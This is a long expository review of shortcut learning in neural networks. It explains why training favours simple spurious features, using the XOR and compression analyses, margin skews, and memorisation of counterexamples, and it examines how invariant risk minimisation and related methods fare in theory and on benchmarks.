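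Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in images. They drew a circle and a square whose colours encoded the two features, and a ResNet-18 network relied on the larger shape even when it was less predictive. When they trained the same type of network on images from Waterbirds, making the background more predictive reduced accuracy on birds in the wrong habitat much more than it would for the best possible classifier. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background or removing the background's colour raised that accuracy. This is direct evidence that availability matters, because these changes make the background harder to use without changing how often it matches the bird.

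### How gradient descent favours the easier feature

Availability predicts which feature a network tends to use, and an analysis of training can show why. Networks learn by gradient descent, which changes every weight a little at each step in whatever direction reduces the error. Shah and colleagues proved that gradient descent alone can make a network ignore a complex feature. In their theorem, the simple feature is −1 for one label and +1 for the other. The complex feature is 0 for one label and either −1 or +1 for the other, so separating the labels with it takes two thresholds.

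*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) explains the proof in terms of the updates to each weight. Every example moves the weight on the simple feature in the same direction, so that weight grows steadily. The updates for the complex feature fluctuate and roughly cancel, because its values −1 and +1 go with the same label and a change that helps with one hurts with the other. By the time the network classifies nearly all new examples correctly, its weights on the complex feature have barely moved from their random starting values.

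In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, Tyler LaBonte and Vidya Muthukumar study how a network learns competing features over a longer stretch of training. An input is a list of d values, each −1 or +1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither value alone is correlated with the label. The third value is the shortcut, which agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of examples. The remaining values are random noise.

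Their theorem covers a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Both layers train together on fresh batches of examples, starting from small random weights. The learning rate η must be small, and the network's width and the batch size must fall within certain ranges. The most restrictive assumption is that λ is much smaller than 1/log d, so counterexamples must become vanishingly rare as the inputs get longer.

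Under these conditions, after roughly log(d)/η steps, the network's accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on examples where the shortcut works and at most d^(−C) on counterexamples, where C is a large constant. For long inputs, these accuracies are nearly 100% and nearly 0%. If the shortcut were absent, such a network could learn XOR in the same number of steps.

The proof divides training into stages:

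1. Each hidden unit has a weight on the shortcut and an output weight, and within a very short time the signs of the two agree.
2. The weights on the shortcut then grow exponentially. The weights for XOR also grow in proportion to their size, but the shortcut receives an additional push that is larger by a factor of about √d.
3. The network soon classifies the ordinary examples with high confidence. Confident correct answers produce almost no error and so almost no further change in the weights, which leaves XOR with very little to drive its growth. The counterexamples still produce large errors, but there are too few of them to matter.

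If a fixed share of the training examples contradicts the shortcut, the shortcut's weights overshoot and then shrink back, which can give the network time to learn XOR as well. In simulations with inputs of length 100, some hidden units learned XOR after about 500 steps while others kept the shortcut.

LaBonte and Muthukumar give a full proof only for the case where λ, the share of counterexamples, approaches zero. For a fixed λ, they analyse one idealised hidden unit, in which the XOR weight grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) · log((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is about 0.40 with 10% counterexamples, 0.09 with 1% and 0.014 with 0.1%. The network may thus learn the core feature from rare counterexamples, but only if training lasts long enough.

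Some of the preference comes from the training algorithm. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), ordinary gradient descent in a two-layer linear network learns the components of the solution one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Spectral gradient descent, an idealised version of the newer Muon algorithm, learns them all at the same speed. Other explanations are based on the network's margin or its kernel. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) find in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that controlling the margin does not remove the preference.

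### Learning as compression

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, set the details of training aside and ask when a complex feature is worth learning. Suppose someone has to send the labels of a dataset to a colleague who already has the images. Sending each label separately takes one bit per image. It may be cheaper to send a rule that predicts the labels and then whatever corrections the rule needs. The total cost is

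description of the rule + N × average cost per label

where N is the number of examples. Under the best possible code, a label costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the rule gave to the correct answer. A perfect rule costs nothing per label. A rule that is right 75% of the time costs 0.81 bits per label, only a little less than sending the label itself.

An example with invented description lengths shows how the best rule can change. Suppose colour matches the label 75% of the time and a rule based on it takes 50 bits to describe, while shape always matches but its rule takes 2,000 bits.

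| Training examples | Total cost of the colour rule | Total cost of the shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 131 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 1,000 | 861 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 2,404 | 2,000 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 8,163 bits | 2,000 bits |

A learner that minimises the total cost uses colour up to about 2,400 examples and shape after that. It would switch at about 6,800 examples if colour were right 95% of the time, and would never switch if colour were always right, as the digit is in the collages.

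More data can also make a network less reliable. Marty and colleagues built a second version of the task with two equally common environments, in which red and green have opposite meanings, so colour alone doesn't predict the label. Each image also carries a watermark, one of 50 patterns that belong to its environment. A network that memorises all 100 patterns can identify the environment and then predict the label from the colour. The digit's shape is right only 85% of the time, so a learner that relies on it needs a further 0.61 bits to encode each label. If the watermark rule takes 10,000 bits to describe and the shape rule again takes 2,000, a learner that minimises the total number of bits for the rule and the labels switches from shape to watermarks at about 13,100 examples. From then on it would fail in any environment with new watermarks.

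To test the theory on real networks, Marty and colleagues first measured the description length of each rule. They trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative and added up the extra error the networks made before learning it. By this measure, a simple feature is one that a network learns from few examples. They used the description lengths to predict the sample size at which networks would switch features, then trained networks on the full data at many sample sizes to find where the switch happened. Across different levels of noise and numbers of watermarks, the predicted and observed sample sizes had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden switch.

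That result is strong, but the setting is narrow, with small networks, images of digits, and features that the researchers could separate cleanly. The description lengths come from how quickly the same kind of network learns each feature alone, so the experiment shows that behaviour on single features predicts behaviour on combinations of them. It leaves open why colour is quick to learn.

The theory also explains why networks preferred a 95% accurate feature to perfect ones. In that dataset, the simple feature was always correct for 90% of examples and useless for the other 10%, and its value showed which group an example belonged to. Switching to a complex feature would therefore save only 0.1 bits per example, so if that feature took 1,000 more bits to describe, the savings would take 10,000 examples to offset them. Shah and colleagues made sure that the networks had enough data to learn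 the complex features in isolation, which is a weaker condition than having enough for the savings to offset the longer description.

### An inbuilt Occam's razor

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) looked for the preference before training. A network with random weights already computes some function, so they drew random weights 100 million times and counted how often each function came up. They used a very small problem, in which a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 128 possible strings of seven bits. There are 2^128 such functions, so if all were equally likely, the same one would almost never come up twice.

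Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. The probability of a function f was roughly proportional to 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is its complexity. Mingard and colleagues estimated complexity by listing the function's 128 outputs and measuring how much a standard compression method could shorten the list.

The exponent matters because the number of functions doubles with each additional bit of complexity. If the probability of each function halves with each bit, the two effects cancel, and random networks are about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 120 would together be about 1,000 times as likely as functions of complexity 20, and a learner would mostly find complex ones.

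To test whether this bias makes networks generalise, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by widening the spread of initial weights in networks with tanh units, which makes complex functions more common. They trained networks with strong and weak bias to fit 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than guessing. The networks with the stronger bias did much better when the true function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex. A wider spread of initial weights also made networks generalise worse on MNIST and CIFAR-10, although these problems are too large for the full calculation.

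This account covers untrained networks. It applies to trained ones only to the extent that gradient descent finds each function about as often as random sampling would. Mingard and colleagues cite evidence that it does so to a first approximation, but add that training may introduce its own biases. The XOR problem suggests that these biases can determine which feature a network learns. For all 128 inputs in numerical order, the XOR of the first two bits is 32 zeros, 64 ones and 32 zeros, while the third bit switches between zeros and ones every 16 places. Both lists compress to very little, and the XOR list is more regular, but gradient descent learns the third bit first because that bit correlates with the label by itself.

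Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. In classical learning theory, if an algorithm chooses from a sufficiently restricted class of functions, its training error is provably likely to be close to its error on new data from the same distribution. This result concerns the whole class, and no similar theorem connects the simplicity of one particular function to its accuracy on new data. In their view, calling the function "simple" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like an established principle. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) similarly describes the bias that Mingard and colleagues found as only a starting point for explaining why networks generalise.

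The objection is fair, but the assumption seems to hold for ordinary image data, since networks with a weaker bias towards simplicity did worse on it. Goldblum and colleagues also argue that the assumption holds for such data.

### Why the same bias both helps and harms

A preference for simple functions helps on an ordinary test set because it rules out the many complex functions that fit the training examples but behave arbitrarily on other inputs.

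Simplicity bias does not protect a network against shortcuts, because a shortcut is a real regularity of the training distribution and often a very simple one. In the collages, the bias leads the network to rely on the digit, which does not reduce accuracy until someone changes which digits go with which vehicles. This harm depends on the shortcut being the simpler feature. When the shortcut requires memorising a large set of watermarks, the same bias leads the network to rely on the core feature until the dataset becomes very large.

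The best strength of simplicity bias depends on the task. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) adjusted the bias in pretrained image models and measured their out-of-distribution accuracy. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, ResNet models improved with a stronger bias, while a vision transformer, which started with a stronger bias than the ResNets, improved with a weaker one. The best strength was different for variants of CIFAR-10.

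One could also reverse the preference for simple solutions. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* accepts that simple solutions are usually better, but argues that a hard problem is unlikely to have a trivial one, so a trivial solution that appears to work is probably a shortcut. This is sensible advice for recognising objects in photographs, an ability that took millions of years to evolve. On the reversed digit dataset, where colour is the core feature, it would lead a developer to reject the correct solution. The developer has to know beforehand whether a problem is hard in this sense.

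## Does it help if the shortcut sometimes fails in the training data?

Colored MNIST is a hard case because neither feature always matches the label. Suppose instead that shape matches the label on every training example and colour on 95% of them. Following colour then gives a training error of 5% and following shape gives none, so the best predictor uses shape. Few examples are needed to tell the two features apart, because the chance that colour matches the label on all of 100 random examples is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

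The counterexamples show that shape predicts the label better than colour in training, but not that it will elsewhere. The recipe of Lin and colleagues still produces a rival process, in which colour matches the label 95% of the time everywhere and shape is a shortcut that happens to be perfect in training. To rule this out, we have to assume that the core feature fully determines the label and the shortcut does not. Colour then cannot be the core feature, because it is wrong 5% of the time. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, make the first half of this assumption their most important condition for an "easy-to-learn" task. They require that the best robust classifier, which uses only core features, makes no errors on any of the distributions it may face.

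The assumption is plausible when people assigned the labels by looking at the object itself, as with the birds in Waterbirds. In other cases, it can lead to choosing the shortcut. If hospital clerks stamp every X-ray after a diagnosis of pneumonia, and the shadow on the lung agrees with the recorded diagnosis 95% of the time, then the stamp is the feature that predicts the diagnosis perfectly, and by the same reasoning it would be chosen over the shadow.

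### When the labels are noisy

Wrong labels break the assumption, but the effect depends on whether the shortcut is correlated with the errors. Flipping a random quarter of the labels in the example above lowers shape's agreement with the labels to 75%. Colour's agreement falls to 72.5% if colour is unrelated to the flips, so shape is still the better predictor. In Colored MNIST, colour is assigned using the labels after the flips, so it carries information about the errors that shape lacks and agrees with 85% of the labels.

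More data then makes the shortcut harder to avoid. Li (2026) works this out in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* for two features that are each +1 or −1 and err independently. Li measures each feature by its correlation with the label (twice its rate of agreement, minus one), which is 0.5 for shape and 0.7 for colour. Whenever the shortcut's correlation, averaged over all training sources, exceeds the core feature's, logistic regression with a penalty on large weights gives exactly the same answers as the shortcut alone, although it could have combined the two features.

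Li also gives a bound for finite samples. If a learner picks whichever of the two features makes fewer errors on n examples, it picks the shortcut with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−nΔ²/8)

where Δ is the difference between the two correlations, here 0.2. That is at least 39% with 100 examples, 92% with 500 and 99.3% with 1,000.

Adopting the shortcut can hurt or help, depending on the new data. In one of Li's simulations, the core feature was right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut 90%, so training favoured the shortcut. The resulting model did worse than guessing on a new source where the shortcut was right 35% of the time, but it was more accurate than the core feature on another where the shortcut was right 85% of the time. The training data were the same in both cases, so a developer could not have used them to predict which outcome to expect.

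Ahuja and colleagues also distinguish core features that are fully informative about the label from those that are only partly informative. In their simple examples, penalizing how much information the model keeps can be enough to avoid the shortcut when the core feature is fully informative. When it is only partly informative, avoiding the shortcut requires comparing environments.

### Why training can fail even when one feature is perfect

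Standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of only 60% on Waterbirds, where it ought to succeed because the core feature predicts the label perfectly and the shortcut does not. To find out why, Nagarajan and colleagues removed as many other difficulties as they could. In their tasks, the core feature has the same distribution everywhere, the shortcut takes only two values in training, and the two are independent once the label is known. They are also separate in the input, so the learner does not have to disentangle them.

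The simplest such task has only four distinct inputs. The core feature equals the label, which is +1 or −1, and the shortcut equals either the label or its opposite. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and predicts the sign of the sum. Its margin is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest training example. Given unlimited time, gradient descent on such data approaches the classifier with the largest margin, which here gives the shortcut zero weight. Rare counterexamples affect the result as much as common examples do, because the margin depends on where the points lie, not on how many examples share a point.

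So the four-point task does not reproduce the failure. Nagarajan and colleagues trace the failure to two properties, geometric skew and statistical skew, that the task leaves out or that unlimited training time hides.

Geometric skew arises because some examples are harder than others. Suppose the core feature has a strength of at least 0.1 in thousands of ordinary examples and at least 0.5 in a handful of counterexamples, none of which happen to be hard. The largest margin comes from the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1. An example's score is the weighted sum of its features, counted as positive if it has the right sign.

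| Classifier | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Hardest ordinary example | Hardest counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 10 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Largest margin | 3.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 + 0.67 = 1 | 1.67 − 0.67 = 1 |

Both classifiers get every training example right, but the one that uses the shortcut needs much smaller weights. If the shortcut then reverses, that classifier misclassifies every example whose core feature is weaker than 0.2.

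Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version. Let R be the size of the core weights needed to fit the counterexamples alone, divided by the size needed to fit all the examples. The largest-margin classifier gives the shortcut a weight between 1 − 2√R and 1/R − 1. If R is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8, so reversing the shortcut lowers an example's score by at least 1.6, which is enough to turn a score of 1 negative. If R is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11.

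The theorem matters in practice only if larger samples need larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They do not explain it, but they suspect that larger samples include rarer and harder examples. They also tested digits with an artificial two-valued shortcut. As they raised the shortcut's correlation with the label in training, the largest-margin classifier became steadily less accurate on test data where that correlation was reversed.

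Statistical skew arises because training stops after a finite time, and it appears even in the four-point task. At the start, every example has the same error and contributes equally to the update. With 95% agreement, the shortcut's weight therefore starts out growing 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 times as fast as the core feature's. Later updates could correct this, but they shrink as the errors do. If the loss falls exponentially with the score, the shortcut's weight levels off near ½ ln(0.95/0.05), or about 1.47, while the core feature's weight keeps growing with the logarithm of training time. The shortcut's relative influence therefore falls in proportion to 1/ln t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. Nagarajan and colleagues prove this rate for all their tasks without geometric skew, multiplied by a factor that increases with the shortcut's correlation.

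One experiment tested the effect of statistical skew on neural networks by using two copies of each image, one with a shortcut that agreed with the label and one with a shortcut that disagreed. The agreeing copies were then duplicated until they outnumbered the others ten to one, which left the geometry of the data unchanged. Networks trained on this unbalanced set relied more on the shortcut than networks trained on the balanced one, on digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs. By the same logic, giving counterexamples more weight can remove statistical skew but not geometric skew, at least for a linear classifier trained to its limit.

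Some influence from the shortcut is harmless. Li proves that in the four-point task, penalised logistic regression gives the shortcut a positive weight that is always smaller than the core feature's. The classifier therefore makes no errors, even when the shortcut reverses. Errors appear when the core feature is weaker in some examples, or when the shortcut is stronger at test time than in training.

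Nagarajan and colleagues also show that, for linear classifiers on these easy tasks, the failure disappears when both skews are removed. They expect deep networks on real data to fail in other ways too, including ways that their conditions deliberately exclude.

### Memorising the counterexamples

A large network can fit a counterexample by memorising it instead of learning the core feature. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) shows how this cancels the benefit of counterexamples. In the paper's simulation, the core feature fully predicts the label, while the shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time but has a signal five times as strong.

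When the inputs contained only these two features, the model used the shortcut first. Most of the remaining error then came from the counterexamples, and the model shifted to the core feature to correct it. Bayat and colleagues then added random values that differed between examples, like the irrelevant pixels in a photograph. The model used these values to memorise the counterexamples. This reduced its training error to zero, leaving no error to correct by learning the core feature.

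Their theorem covers a linear model with a very small penalty on its weights and a growing number of examples. Without the random values, the model's accuracy on new examples approaches 100%. With enough random values and a strong enough shortcut, its answers on new examples approach those of the shortcut alone. The model fits the training data perfectly in both cases, so you can't tell them apart by training accuracy.

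Experiments in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) suggest that the same process occurs inside deep networks. During training, a small set of neurons strongly affected accuracy on the counterexamples but hardly affected it on the ordinary examples. This would explain how a network can correctly classify all 56 waterbirds on land in its training set and still do badly on new ones.

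Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that the problem can affect every method that fits its training data perfectly, even when the method knows which environment each example came from. Each input in their model has the form

x = y·μ_c + θ·y·μ_s + noise

where y is the label, +1 or −1, and μ_c and μ_s are the directions of the core feature and the shortcut. The number θ sets the shortcut's strength and sign. It has one value in each of two training environments, for instance 1 and 0, and can be anything from −1 to 1 in testing. The noise is normally distributed, and the inputs have far more dimensions than there are examples.

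For suitable signal strengths, noise and dimensions, if a method learns a classifier from these data that separates the two labels with a margin, however small the required margin, then with a probability of at least 99% that classifier has an error of at least 50% for some θ. The core direction μ_c also separates the training data, and it has almost no error for any θ. But many other directions fit the data at least as well, and no method can reliably tell from the data which one is μ_c.

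The proof depends on how a classifier fits noisy examples in many dimensions. The data contain no information about directions outside the span of the examples, so a learned classifier is in effect a weighted sum of the examples. Their noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the classifier must give some weight to each example it fits. Each example from the first environment that gets weight also adds a little of μ_s to the classifier. With enough such examples, the classifier contains at least as much of the shortcut as of the core feature, and for some θ the two cancel out.

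Wald and colleagues avoid this by fitting in two stages. They split each environment's examples in half and use one half to train a separate classifier for each environment. They use the other half to choose only two numbers, the weights for combining the classifiers, requiring that positive examples get the same average score in both environments. If θ is 1 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second, the two classifiers are roughly μ_c + μ_s and μ_c + 0.5μ_s. Subtracting half of the first from the second cancels the shortcut term and leaves 0.5μ_c.

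In a simulation with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, IRM and four other established robust-learning methods beat standard training when the inputs had few dimensions. With more dimensions, these methods fitted every training example and lost their advantage, while the two-stage method kept working. The result was similar on Waterbirds, using a linear classifier on features from a pretrained network. A penalty meant to equalise error rates between the two backgrounds stopped working beyond about 1,000 features, where the ordinary classifier began to fit all the training images. With the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the gap by an average of 20% regardless of the number of features.

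The theorem shows that an assumption strong enough to make the core feature learnable may not help a method that must fit every training example. It applies to linear classifiers and to signal strengths chosen to produce the failure, so it does not prove that a deep network with perfect training accuracy must rely on a shortcut.

### Longer training

If the counterexamples keep changing, a network cannot memorise them, and longer training should help. Xu, Zeng and Paisley (2026), in *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, tested this as part of a study of models that generate sound for video. In the simplified version, a small network predicts a sound from a list of numbers that stands for a video. Each video shows one of eight events, which determines what the sound is like, and one of eight appearances, which has no effect on the sound. In training, the appearance matches the event with a set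 probability and is otherwise random. In the test data, the appearance has no link to the event.

The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted sound on those test data. The network's error is about 0.001 on data where the link is intact.

| Length of training | Correlation 0.80 | Correlation 0.90 | Correlation 0.95 | Correlation 0.99 | Correlation 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 steps | 0.0033 | 0.0049 | 0.0099 | 0.0519 | 0.1046 |
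| 1,500 steps | 0.0018 | 0.0021 | 0.0028 | 0.0216 | 0.1131 |
| 6,000 steps | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 | 0.1320 |

Longer training removed nearly all of the shortcut's effect at correlations up to 0.95, and even at 0.99, where fewer than one example in a hundred contradicted the shortcut. At 0.99, though, the error after 400 steps was still about 35 times the final error. At complete correlation, longer training increased the error.

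This agrees with the analysis of fixed and vanishing shares of counterexamples in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. It does not contradict the results on memorisation, because Xu and colleagues drew their training examples from a random generator, so the network probably met new counterexamples throughout training. With a fixed dataset, further steps repeat the same few counterexamples. The compression account of simplicity bias also implies that a complex core feature is worth learning only when there are enough examples.

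Counterexamples also have to cover the right cases. When Xu and colleagues varied the appearance for only some events, the network learned the core feature for those events and kept the shortcut for the others. Its error was 0.0012 on the events with varied appearances and 0.049 on the rest. A dataset with many cows on beaches may therefore do little to help a network recognize camels on grass.

These figures come from small networks and artificial data. Xu and colleagues also tested MMAudio, a pretrained model that generates sound for real videos, and found that recolouring a video often changed the sound. Adding random noise of the same magnitude changed the sound at least as often, so the test could not show that the model relied on colour as a shortcut.

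### Can too few failures be better than many?

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) reports a case where, unexpectedly, a shortcut did more damage when it failed more often. Chou and Hoang trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label is whether the sum is even or odd, and the shortcut is whether the largest number is even or odd. The core feature is always right, so the task meets the favourable assumption.

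Each training set had 16,384 lists, and the shortcut agreed with the label in 50%, 70% or 90% of them. Chou and Hoang trained every network 30 times from different random starts, for up to 15,000 passes through the data. They counted a run as successful if the network got all 2,048 separate counterexamples right at some checkpoint.

| Network | Successful runs, 50% agreement | 70% agreement | 90% agreement |
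|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two attention heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one attention head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two attention heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang attribute the success of the larger networks to shortcut saturation. Once a network has learned the shortcut, ordinary examples barely change its weights, as in the XOR problem, and most of the remaining updates come from counterexamples. By the end of training in the two-layer, two-head networks with 90% agreement, updates from counterexamples were on average 17 times as large as those from ordinary examples. The attention heads first focused on the largest number, but in successful runs they later shifted away from it.

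The size of these updates cannot be the whole explanation. One-layer networks that kept using the shortcut had a ratio of about 9, as expected of any network that has stopped changing. If ordinary examples are nine times as common, each counterexample's update must be nine times as large for the updates to cancel out. Chou and Hoang describe their evidence as correlational and suggest that a second layer gives the network room to learn the true rule alongside the shortcut.

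The balanced data may also be a poor baseline. The shortcut is useless at 50% agreement, so a network that fails there fails because it has not learned to compute whether the sum is even. This is hard to learn because no single number in the list gives a useful clue. When the numbers ran only from 0 to 10, which made the rule easier, the two-layer, two-head network succeeded in all ten runs on balanced data. Imbalance may therefore help by getting the network started on a hard problem, a benefit that would disappear when the core feature is easy to learn.

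A variant with three labels fits this reading. The label was the remainder when the sum was divided by three, and the shortcut was the remainder when the first number was divided by three. The two-layer, two-head network never succeeded when the shortcut agreed with the label a third of the time, which is chance. It succeeded in 90% of runs when they agreed half the time and in 93% when they agreed only 15% of the time, so a shortcut that agreed less often than chance helped about as much as one that agreed more often.

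The effect of network size is less consistent. When the three-label task used the largest number as the shortcut, the best two-layer network succeeded in 27% of runs and a one-layer network in 50%. Chou and Hoang did not test methods that give counterexamples more weight, so their results do not show that such methods are harmful.

Success was also often temporary. At 90% agreement and with a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs of the two-layer, two-head network reached perfect accuracy on the counterexamples, but 15 of them later went back to relying almost entirely on the shortcut. To stop training at the right moment, a developer would need a separate set of known counterexamples, and so would already have to know what the shortcut is.

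## Do data from several environments settle the matter?

In the digit example, data from two environments do settle the matter. Only the core feature agrees with the label equally often in both, so anyone who knows which environment each image came from can tell the two processes apart. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that dataset makers often destroy this information. The creators of MNIST, for example, shuffled digits from different writers so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes.

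### How invariant risk minimisation works

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) turns the comparison between environments into a training objective. Arjovsky and colleagues introduce it with a small regression problem, in which a core feature X1 influences a quantity Y, and Y influences a shortcut X2:

X1 = noise with variance σ²
Y = X1 + noise with variance σ²
X2 = Y + noise with variance 1

The variance σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The table gives the best weights for predicting Y in each.

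| Features used | Best weights, σ² = 10 | Best weights, σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 only | 1 | 1 |
| X2 only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.09 on X1, 0.91 on X2 | 0.05 on X1, 0.95 on X2 |

Only the rule based on X1 alone is the same in both environments. Standard training would produce a model that relies mostly on X2, which is nearly a copy of Y in these data. That model would make enormous errors if a later environment fixed X2 at a million. Minimising the error in the worst training environment would not help. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to minimising a weighted average of the environments' errors, and minimising any such average also gives a model that relies on X2.

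For inputs such as images, nobody has listed the features in advance. IRM therefore divides the model into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier on top of it. It looks for the lowest total error among models whose classifier is the best possible one for that representation in every environment at once. This is a search within a search, so in practice IRM minimises an approximation:

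Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R_e(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Here R_e is the error in environment e, and w is a single number that multiplies the model's output. The model incurs a penalty if scaling all its outputs slightly up or down would lower the error in some environment. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

A Colored MNIST model that follows colour with 85% confidence in every answer is overconfident where colour is right 80% of the time and underconfident where it is right 90% of the time. Its penalty is about 0.0075 in each environment. A model that follows shape with 75% confidence is calibrated in both environments and has no penalty. But the colour model's average logarithmic loss is lower, at 0.42 against 0.56, so the shape model has the lower total only if λ is large, above about 19.

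IRM assumes that the core feature has the same relation to the label in every environment, including future ones, and that the shortcut's relation to the label differs between training environments. Splitting a dataset at random doesn't help, because both parts are samples of the same distribution. Splitting it by an arbitrary variable may produce real differences, but it can also make the core feature unstable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, warns that a shortcut can look invariant when the environments fail to vary the right factors. If people in two countries both photograph 85% of their cows on grass, the grass's relation to the label looks as stable as the cow's.

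### How many environments are enough?

Two environments were enough on Colored MNIST, which has one shortcut. With several shortcuts, a combination of them can be stable even though each one varies. Suppose X-rays from two hospitals contain a metal token and a characteristic brightness, both measured with the same amount of noise. For patients with pneumonia, the token's strength averages 2 at the first hospital and 1 at the second, while the brightness averages 1 at the first and 2 at the second. For healthy patients, the signs are reversed. Their sum averages 3 at both hospitals for patients with pneumonia, so IRM would accept it. At a third hospital where both average 1, the sum would average 2, so it would no longer be stable, and no other combination would be stable across all three.

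Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove the general rule for linear models with normally distributed features. Given unlimited data from each environment, IRM finds the best classifier based on core features only if there are more environments than shortcut dimensions. Otherwise, some classifier that uses shortcuts also satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training error, so IRM selects it instead.

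The result for nonlinear models is more pessimistic. It relies on constructing a predictor that uses only core features on inputs near the centres of the training environments and behaves like a predictor from standard training everywhere else. When there are many shortcut dimensions, nearly all training examples lie close to their environment's centre, so IRM's penalty is tiny. In a sufficiently different environment, nearly all examples lie far from those centres. If the shortcuts also reverse strongly enough there, the predictor's error can exceed 97%. The construction proves that IRM's objective allows such a predictor, but not that training a network would produce it.

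Extra environments may not help when the core feature fully determines the label, as the bird does in Waterbirds. That property helps standard training, because every example where the shortcut disagrees with the label is then evidence against using it. Ahuja and colleagues show why the same property causes a problem for IRM in classification. Suppose the core feature and the shortcut are each +1 or −1, the label equals the core feature, and a classifier gives them weights of 1 and 0.9. The classifier makes no errors in any training environment. Since no other classifier can do better in any of them, it passes the test for invariance. If the shortcut's values later doubled to +2 and −2, the classifier would mislabel every example where the two features disagree, and even infinitely many environments with the original values would not reveal this.

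This example counts only right and wrong answers, while practical versions of IRM also respond to confidence. Still, Ahuja and colleagues report the same pattern in networks. IRM beat standard training by about 50 percentage points on the original Colored MNIST but did no better on a version without label noise.

Later work reduced the number of environments needed in the linear case. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) compares the average input for one label across environments. Core features contribute the same amount to each average, so the averages differ only in shortcut directions. The method removes those directions and trains an ordinary classifier on the rest. It needs one more environment than there are shortcut dimensions, as IRM does. A second version compares the spread of the inputs and needs only two environments,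 provided the shortcut features are more widely spread in one than in the other. This version would not help in the X-ray example, where the noise is the same at every hospital.

Having more classes also helps. According to *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023), comparing averages for each of k classes divides the required number of environments by roughly k. A problem with 100 shortcut dimensions and ten classes would need 11 environments instead of 101.

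### IRM's record on benchmarks

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* compared IRM and other methods with standard training under equal conditions, using a test suite called DomainBed. None beat standard training by a significant margin. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) lists the accuracies by dataset, in per cent.

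| Dataset | Standard training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 52.0 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.5 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 83.5 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 64.3 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 47.6 |
| Average | 70.9 | 70.6 |

The result on Colored MNIST is surprising, since Arjovsky and colleagues designed the dataset to show IRM's advantage and reported 66.9% in the test environment. DomainBed tests on each environment in turn, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a model that used only shape would score about 73% each time. The choice of λ is one likely reason for the result. Developers commonly choose such settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, and *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* found that this worked better than holding out a whole environment. On Colored MNIST, however, this method favours a λ small enough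 to let the model use colour.

*Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) later compared IRM with standard training by using each to train only the final stage, on features from a network trained in the standard way. Across five datasets, IRM averaged 60.1% and standard training 62.0%. IRM's average was lower because of one dataset, DomainNet, where it scored 22.7% against 33.5%. On the other four, IRM was slightly ahead on average.

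Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, offer an explanation for why these methods are hard to tune. They study a simple model in which the weight of a feature after training is

( |a| − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ)) ) / (m + λ₄γ), or zero if the numerator is negative

Here a is how well the feature predicts the label, γ is how much the feature's behaviour differs between environments, μ is the ordinary penalty on large weights, and m depends on the feature's scale. Some invariance penalties act like λ₂ and remove an unstable feature completely at a finite strength, while others act like λ₄ and only shrink it.

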